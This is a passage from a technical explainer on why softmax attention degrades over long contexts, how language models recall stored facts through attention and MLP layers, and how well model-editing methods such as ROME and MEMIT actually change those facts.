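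Like BlockSearch, Google's Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no training on this task, also declined, falling from 95.0 to 16.2 on the same web-search queries. Nobody outside Google can inspect its attention weights, so this is evidence of the same failure but not of the same cause. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a conventional search model, which compares a single vector for each document with a vector for the query. It never attends across documents, yet it fell from 95.5 to 20.2, and its scores at the sizes in between were also within four points of Gemini's. This is a reason to doubt that dispersion explains most of the decline. A larger collection contains more documents that look right, which makes the task harder for any method.

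### Four ways to sharpen attention

The simplest remedy is to multiply the scores by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of competing items and $s$ is a learned constant. This is known as scalable softmax. The relevant item's weight in the toy case becomes roughly

$$a \approx \frac{1}{1+N^{1-s\Delta}}$$

If $s\Delta$ is above 1, the weight no longer falls as $N$ grows. Gollapudi and colleagues started training with $s = 0.43$. With that value, a lead of 5 keeps nearly all the weight on the relevant item. A lead of 2 is slightly too small, so the weight falls from about 0.34 to 0.22 as the number of items goes from 101 to 10,001. Without the scaling, it would fall from about 0.07 to less than 0.001. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the temperature now depends on length.

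A learned sink adds a constant to the softmax denominator. Like the attention sinks in the previous section, it scales down a head's whole output, so it does not change the right document's share of the remaining attention.

Sparse attention removes most of the documents that compete for attention weight. Gollapudi and colleagues ranked the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and let the later layers attend only to the top 256. The softmax in those layers therefore divides its weight among at most 256 documents, however large the collection is. But the later layers cannot recover a relevant document that ranked below the top 256.

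With the largest collections, these changes gave the following Recall@1:

| Method | Web search (10,000 documents) | HotpotQA (10,000) | Natural Questions (8,607) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Log scaling | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Shortlist of 256 | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Log scaling and shortlist | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional search model | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

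Log scaling and the shortlist close most of the gap between BlockSearch and the conventional search model, so dispersion clearly caused some of the lost accuracy. But on web search, BlockSearch had scored 95.8 with 500 documents, and even the best combination reaches only 20.5 with 10,000. The shortlist contained the right document for 96% of these queries, yet the model named it for fewer than one in five. Most of the failures therefore came after the shortlist was made, when the model could not tell the right document from 255 plausible alternatives.

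The attention methods had a clearer advantage on LIMIT, a dataset of short biographies with questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?". A single vector is a poor summary of a long list of likes. With 10,000 biographies, log scaling and a shortlist together scored 13.5%, against 2.9% for the conventional search model. This combination slows the decline but does not stop it, since it had scored 50.1% with only 46 biographies.

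The fourth remedy, entmax, replaces softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax, and higher values of $\alpha$ produce more zeros. In the toy case with $\alpha = 1.5$, a common choice, a relevant token that leads by 2 or more gets all the weight, however many distractors there are. If it leads by only 1, the distractors can get some weight, but its own weight is always more than a quarter. With softmax, its weight would fall towards zero in both cases as the number of distractors grew.

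In practice, entmax alone did less well than this suggests. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a passkey hidden in texts of about 16,000 tokens. The models found it 0.8% of the time with softmax, 1.2% with entmax and 75.2% with log-scaled softmax. A version of entmax in which each head also learns how to rescale its scores with text length reached 97.4%. This version also did best on a harder variant of the test with 8,000 tokens, but it succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

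No method was best on every task. Vasylenko and colleagues trained very small models on sequences of 64 tokens. At 1,024 times that length, the length-aware entmax looked up stored pairs with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for log scaling and 3.0% for softmax. Log scaling was better at copying sequences 64 times longer than in training, with 95.8% accuracy compared with 86.6% for the length-aware entmax. Every method failed completely at sorting sequences eight times the training length. Sorting depends on every item in the sequence, so a head that ignores most of them may not help.

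Entmax also has a practical drawback, because the model has to compute every score before it can discard any. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) therefore applies entmax to summaries of 64-token blocks and uses ordinary softmax within the blocks that entmax keeps. The number of blocks it keeps can vary, whereas most sparse methods keep a fixed number, which may be too many for an easy question and too few for a hard one. Huang and colleagues also prove that dispersion can return in these fixed-number methods, even though the final softmax covers only a few blocks. Some of the methods choose their blocks by averaging softmax weights from several heads, and those weights have already spread over the whole text.

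On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, 8-billion-parameter models using ordinary softmax attention over the whole text averaged 85.3 at 16,000 tokens. DashAttention averaged 83.6 while skipping about three quarters of the blocks, and two methods that keep a fixed number of blocks averaged 78.9 and 55.0. Softmax was therefore still slightly better than the best sparse method at this length, after training on equally long texts, and the main benefit of the sparse methods was speed. In the other experiments, softmax failed mostly at lengths far beyond those in training.

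### How current models do

In 2025, Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, tested 18 of the best commercial models. Its report, *Context Rot*, found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

A common test since then is MRCR v2 (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026). It hides several requests with the same format, along with their responses, in a long text, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. Because the hidden passages resemble one another, the model has to tell them apart as well as find them. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports that with eight hidden passages and a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 26.3%, both in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% in February 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model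 released in September 2026, gives a score of 96.3% for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Willison (2026) suggested in *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post from the day of the release, that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long contexts. That seems about right for this type of search. It does not conflict with the dispersion theorem, since a million tokens may be well short of the length at which the bound starts to matter. OpenAI's announcement also does not describe the model's attention mechanism, which may not be a softmax over every token. The gain could come from a different design, more training on long texts, or both.

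A model that is good at finding hidden text in a long context may not be as good at other long-context tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested MSA-4B, a model built for very long inputs. It does almost perfectly on needle-in-a-haystack tests, but its Recall@1 on the web-search collection fell from 93.8 to 16.0. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how well the newest models would do on that collection.

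Tasks that require several connected steps also still seem harder. GraphWalks gives a model a large network as a list of links. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when finding the items that link directly to a given one. When tracing links outwards through the network, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

### A relevant passage can be false

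A model has to find the right passage before it can base an answer on the supplied text. All of these tests measure that step, but none measures whether the passage is true. MRCR v2 gives full marks for reproducing the hidden response, regardless of its content. In the web-search collection, the right document is the one annotators matched to the query.

The remedies also do not favour true passages over false ones. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains two that give different dates for the same treaty, and the wrong one scores 1 point higher because its wording is closer to the question. Ordinary softmax gives the wrong document about 2.7 times the weight of the right one. Log scaling with $s = 0.43$ raises this to about 52 times, and entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ would give the right document no weight if the gap were 2 points.

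## Where in the model does a remembered fact come from?

When the context does not contain the answer, the model has to produce it from its trained weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example "Beats Music is owned by", which a model can complete with "Apple". Researchers call "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation and "Apple" the attribute. The standard account of how the model gets from the first two to the third has three stages:

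1. In early layers, attention heads at "Music" bring in information from "Beats", so the residual stream at "Music" comes to represent the company. The whole name can only come together at its last token, because the causal mask hides "Music" from "Beats".
2. MLP layers at "Music" add attributes of the company, such as its industry, its products and its owner. They add many attributes because the mask also hides "is owned by" from this position, so nothing there indicates which one the prompt needs.
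3. Information about the relation reaches the final position, "by". Later attention heads at that position attend to "Music" and carry over the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

The evidence for this account built up over about three years, mostly from models far smaller than today's.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but early research on the inside of these models concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the interpretation of these layers as memories. They wrote an MLP layer in much the same form as attention:

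$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, the key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first matrix, the value $v_i$ is the matching row of its second matrix, and $f$ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The keys and values in an attention head come from the tokens in the context, whereas those in an MLP layer are trained weights that are the same for every prompt. The coefficients in an MLP layer also do not have to sum to one.

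To see what the keys match, the researchers picked 160 at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which has 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows.

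The values were harder to interpret. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top-ranked token was almost never the next word in the text that best matched its key. In the upper layers, it was the next word up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

This is good evidence that MLP layers associate patterns with continuations, but "television shows" is a topic rather than a fact. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single pair, so the output was a blend of many pairs. The study did not determine whether these pairs were responsible for a particular factual answer.

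### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where in the model a remembered fact comes from, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore a single vector, at one position and one layer, to its value in the clean run. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{\text{restored}}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, then

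$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_*$$

The indirect effect measures how much of the lost answer a single vector brings back.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Vectors at the final position in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The peak at the subject's last token was the new finding, because it occurs before the model has processed the relation.

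When the researchers restored only the MLP contributions at the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then restored a vector but held the later MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. The vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they had been acting through the MLP layers above them. Doing the same with attention made no similar difference.

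Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the final position. They also changed the facts the model gave by editing one MLP matrix, but later work showed that a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds vectors that can restore an answer, but it does not show how the information reaches the final position. To investigate this, Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens. They set those attention scores to $-\infty$, as the causal mask does for later tokens, across several neighbouring layers at a time. They tested about 1,200 prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

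Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before the model uses the subject's vector.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For a typical subject, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, compared with about 4% of the top tokens for the average of the name's original embeddings. Cancelling the early MLP layers cut the subject token's overlap with Wikipedia by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This supports the second stage of the account, in which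 MLP layers add the attributes.

For the third stage, they checked what the attention layers added at the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the attention cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many, not just copying the most prominent one.

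Some heads seem to store facts as well as carry them. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own value and output matrices mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The split between MLP layers that store facts and heads that carry them is therefore only approximate.

The study used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the results describe successful recall. But the lists of attributes also include some that could contribute to errors. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

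### Other models, other routes

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found a different order of events. On prompts about capitals, two attention heads late in GPT-2 small moved the country's name, such as "France", to the final position, and a later MLP layer turned it into "Paris". This matches the logit-lens result on Poland and Warsaw from the first section. The two accounts overlap, because one of these heads could map some countries to their capitals by itself.

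The balance between components also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 XL.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe this broad outline as the canonical picture, but with several mechanisms whose effects add up. They trained probes on what individual attention heads contributed just before the model wrote the answer. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probes picked the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time.

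### How an answer wins by addition

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the last stage in more detail, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They measured how much each head added to the logits of possible answers, and which tokens in the prompt that contribution came from. On a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raised the logit of "Italy":

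- Subject heads attend mostly to "Colosseum" and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend mostly to "country of" and raise the names of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the final position raise many countries, without favouring the correct one.

"Rome" gets support from the subject and "Spain" from the relation, but "Italy" gets support from both. No single component has to pick out the correct answer alone, and most could not.

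Subject heads are also insensitive to the relation in the prompt. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised "basketball". Relation heads raise some cities more than others when the prompt is about a capital, but these preferences hardly change from one country to the next. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which confirms that these heads do not depend much on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models.

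A sum of this kind can favour a plausible wrong answer. Suppose that the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the components make the following contributions to the logits (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Canberra | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Paris | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The relation favours Canberra, but Sydney's stronger association with Australia gives it the higher total, making it $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ times as probable as Canberra. The totals don't distinguish an answer that the training text stated from one that is merely associated with both halves of the question.

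If the weights hold almost nothing about an obscure building, the subject heads add almost nothing, but the relation heads and MLP layers still raise the scores of a set of countries. The model then answers with the highest-scoring country, unless another mechanism prevents it, such as the features for familiar names covered in a later section.

Chughtai and colleagues did not test how often errors arise in these ways. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found many wrong candidates of both types near the top of the output, as expected under the additive account.

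### Two facts in one pass

Some questions require the model to combine two remembered facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have recalled first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

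The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. For this prompt, they traced which features activated which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to activate features that make the model output "Austin".

They then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for outputting a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features recorded on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".

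The result is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step the model never wrote down. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the second step used the state represented in the residual stream, and nothing corrected the mismatch. An error could spread the same way, since a model that recalled the wrong state by itself would probably name that state's capital.

The researchers also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step recall. This example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the heads attended where they did.

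### Facts as a sum of outer products

The experiments suggest that weight matrices work as memories. A simple mathematical model shows how one matrix can hold many facts at once. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each input $x$, such as a country, an embedding vector $e_x$ of length one, and each answer $y$ a vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the matrix is

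$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that turns $e_x$ into $u_{f(x)}$. Multiplying the whole sum by the embedding for France gives

$$W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{x \neq \text{France}} (e_x \cdot e_{\text{France}})\, u_{f(x)}$$

The first part is the right answer. The rest is interference from every other fact in the matrix, and its size depends on how similar the other inputs are to France. The memory then outputs the answer whose vector best matches the result.

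If all the embeddings were at right angles to one another, there would be no interference. But at most $d$ vectors with $d$ entries can be at right angles to one another, so the matrix could hold only $d$ facts. Random vectors are nearly at right angles, which keeps the interference small enough for the right answer to score highest even when the matrix holds far more than $d$ facts.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for random vectors. With $n$ facts in the matrix, the score of the right answer is about 1, and each wrong answer gets a random score with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the typical size. The right answer stops winning when the largest wrong score reaches 1:

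$$\frac{\sqrt{2n\log n}}{d} = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 = 2n\log n$$

This argument is only a sketch, but they prove that for large $d$, above the threshold some matrix recalls every fact, and below it no matrix does. The plain sum of outer products is slightly worse than the best matrix. They prove that it works when $d^2$ is more than $8n\log n$, and they reduce the 8 to the limit of 2 by reserving a small part of the matrix to repair the facts that the sum gets wrong.

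With $d = 1{,}000$, the matrix has a million parameters, and the formula gives a capacity of about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for vectors at right angles. Since the matrix has $d^2$ parameters, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from the logarithm.

Interference between stored facts can also cause mistakes. A matrix that holds too many facts can return a wrong answer even if all the facts are true, though Barnfield and colleagues show that the right answer can still rank near the top. In a trained model, related entities tend to have similar vectors, so facts about similar things would interfere most. A model that gets a small country's capital wrong would then probably give the capital of another small country.

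### Attention or MLP?

Nichani and colleagues also asked which part of a transformer has to store facts. They considered a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Each input contained a subject and a relation hidden among meaningless tokens, and the model had to output the matching answer. They proved that the model can do this perfectly if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Attention needs some capacity in both cases to pick out the subject and relation, but either layer can store the facts.

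In experiments that trained models of many shapes on a factual recall task, the number of facts a model learned grew linearly with its total parameters, and attention and MLP parameters could largely substitute for each other. The architecture therefore does not determine where a fact is stored, which may partly explain why studies of different trained models disagree.

Training also goes through a stage that resembles hallucination. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to answer from the relation alone, and only later learns to use the subject. Asked for the capital of France in the early stage, it would give the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a simplified form of attention and saw the same pattern in an experiment with ordinary softmax. The model's output in the early stage is much like what the relation heads in Pythia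 would produce without the subject heads.

Two papers from 2026 divide the work differently. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, put the facts in the embeddings. The vector for each subject $s$ is a sum of the vectors for its attributes:

$$e_s = \sum_r P_r\, a_{r(s)}$$

Here $a_{r(s)}$ is the vector for the answer to relation $r$, and $P_r$ places it in a part of the embedding reserved for that relation. A person's vector might hold "London" in the part for birthplace and "physicist" in the part for occupation. The MLP layer only has to select the part for the relation in the prompt, and a set of attention heads could do the same.

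The MLP layer and the length of each embedding then grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The total parameter count stays similar, though, because the embedding table needs a row for every subject.

Small transformers trained on random facts learned solutions of this kind. In the clearest test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained MLP layer and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a new set of facts. The layer still produced the right answers without retraining, so it could not have been storing the old facts. Their tests on pretrained language models are preliminary, but they note that names in real text often span several tokens, so such a vector may appear in the middle layers rather than in the embedding table. The attribute-rich vector at "Music" in the three-stage account fits that description.

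The same paper proves a limit on answering questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer in a single pass, a model needs either an MLP layer whose width grows with the number of facts or an embedding whose length grows exponentially with the number of steps. It needs neither if it can write out each intermediate answer.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), a fixed MLP layer stores the facts and attention identifies which relation the prompt is about. For example, the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" does not mention nationality, so the model has to infer that relation from stored facts about Einstein and Newton before it can recall the answer for Curie. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to output the relation and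 then the answer. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, because the model only had to learn how to use facts it already stored.

### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. Because they had drawn these details at random, they could calculate how much information there was to learn. For example, a birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to encode.

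Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a birth date takes up about eight parameters. With 100 presentations, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Models without MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations, which agrees with Nichani and colleagues' finding that attention can store facts too.

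By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the researchers think English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. But the training data would have to be unusually clean. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after training on each fact 100 times. Putting a special token before every useful passage, much like naming a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

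*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports another estimate, by Morris and colleagues in 2025, of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The Morris study separated memorisation from generalisation, so its figure does not measure quite the same thing as the first estimate. Both estimates count stored information regardless of whether it is true, since a false birth date takes up the same 16 bits as a true one.

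Li tested whether real models follow a similar pattern, using 1,400 questions that range from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. This relationship is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter if there are many more facts at each step towards obscurity. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. A model cannot work out a founding date from other knowledge, so better training does not remove the need to store it.

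### Recall has a direction

A model can often recall a fact in only one direction, whereas facts stored like encyclopedia entries could be looked up from either end. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to generalise to "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model that learns from the sentence "The mayor of Eastford is Dana Pell" may later answer "Who is the mayor of Eastford?" correctly but fail on "Which town is Dana Pell the mayor of?".

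The three-stage account offers an explanation, though Chughtai and colleagues call it partial and their evidence for it indirect. Training on the sentence strengthens the weights that add "Dana Pell" to the vector at "Eastford" and the heads that carry that name to the final position. Neither change helps the model add "Eastford" to the vector at "Pell". Current models also tend to use separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, so a name in the prompt is represented differently from the same name as an answer.

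The memory in Huang and colleagues' paper works in every direction only because they built it to store each fact three times. One set of weights maps subject and relation to answer, another maps answer and relation to subject, and a third maps subject and answer to relation. Ordinary training on "A is B" does little to make a model learn more than one of these mappings.

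## Can one fact be traced to one place?

If a model stored each fact in one layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how well each layer could restore the right answer. They then edited the model at nine layers, one at a time, to make it give a false answer.

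The popular editing methods target layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing worked regardless of where those effects were strongest. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

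Scores so close to 100% leave little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact, where tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Edits also succeeded at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored there.

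### What an edit does to a weight matrix

The editing method in the main experiment was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. It changes the second matrix of a single MLP layer, which they treat as a memory that maps keys to values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. It finds the key $k_*$, which is the matrix's usual input at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over a small set of texts that end with the name.
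2. It searches for a value $v_*$, an output that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It adds one outer product to the matrix $W$, so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$, so the side effect depends on how much the two keys overlap. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length one, a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.3 with $k_*$ would get 30% of the change made for $k_*$.

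The formula works regardless of the previous value of $Wk_*$, so the edited layer need not have stored the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. The mismatch is therefore mainly evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact.

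Later studies support this. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited three models at every layer and compared the best layer for each fact with a single fixed layer for a whole dataset. The fixed layer's success rate was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the best possible, although the gap reached 7.6 points on one dataset. The best fixed layer was in a different part of the network in each model but changed little between datasets. Causal tracing still chose better layers than random selection. On GPT-2 XL, a gradient-based method improved on causal tracing's overall score by only about 2% on average.

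Another method, fine-tuning, continues ordinary training on the new fact. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) applied it to one part of the model at a time and found near-perfect success with nearly any module in any layer of the three models tested. If editing works almost everywhere, a successful edit in one location is weak evidence that the original fact was stored there.

### Does the old fact go away?

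An edited model can give the new answer and still retain the old one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the logit lens showed no token associated with South Africa among the ten most likely until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model processed the edited fact differently from the one it had learned.

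*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes that the original facts remain encoded after edits with ROME or MEMIT, a version of ROME for editing many facts at once. According to the paper, the edits work through "overattention", in which attention heads focus too strongly on the edited information and keep the model from giving the old answer. The researchers used a few edits to train a sparse mask, which switches off a small part of the model. The mask also recovered the original answers for facts outside that set, which would be impossible if each edit had overwritten one stored fact.

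Edited facts are also more easily lost in later training than facts learned in pretraining, according to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025). The paper's hypothesis, which it did not test directly, is that an edit is concentrated in one layer, while a fact seen in many different phrasings during pretraining is spread over several.

### Changes that should and should not spread

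Changing one fact often means that others should change too. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits also change such related facts and leave other facts about the subject unchanged. The tests counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already got the other necessary facts right. The editing methods still averaged 38–66% across the tests.

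Cohen and colleagues got better results with the simplest alternative, which was to leave the weights alone and start the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. In a sample of ROME's failures, the model had kept its original answer in only 20–27% of cases, and otherwise declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. Editing a fact in a model is therefore unlike correcting a database entry, where every lookup returns the new value.

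Edits can also affect facts that should stay the same. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between a model's residual-stream vectors for two facts, taken at the subject's last token before any edit. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise correlations, but the ROME formula also predicts that more similar facts will be disturbed more. Facts with no obvious connection can have overlapping vectors, so an edit about politics could change an answer about music.

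More realistic tests have also lowered the reported success rates. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded and had cut off its output at the right length. Results varied widely by method, with ROME reaching 58.5% and another method 1.2%. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

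Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested what a model learns from an edit. They used nine methods to make edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then gave the model negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts in one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones. When they edited the model with the negated sentence instead, it still gave the answer the edit was meant to rule out to 81.5% of the ordinary prompts. The model seems to learn a link between a name and a word more than a fact about someone's mother tongue.

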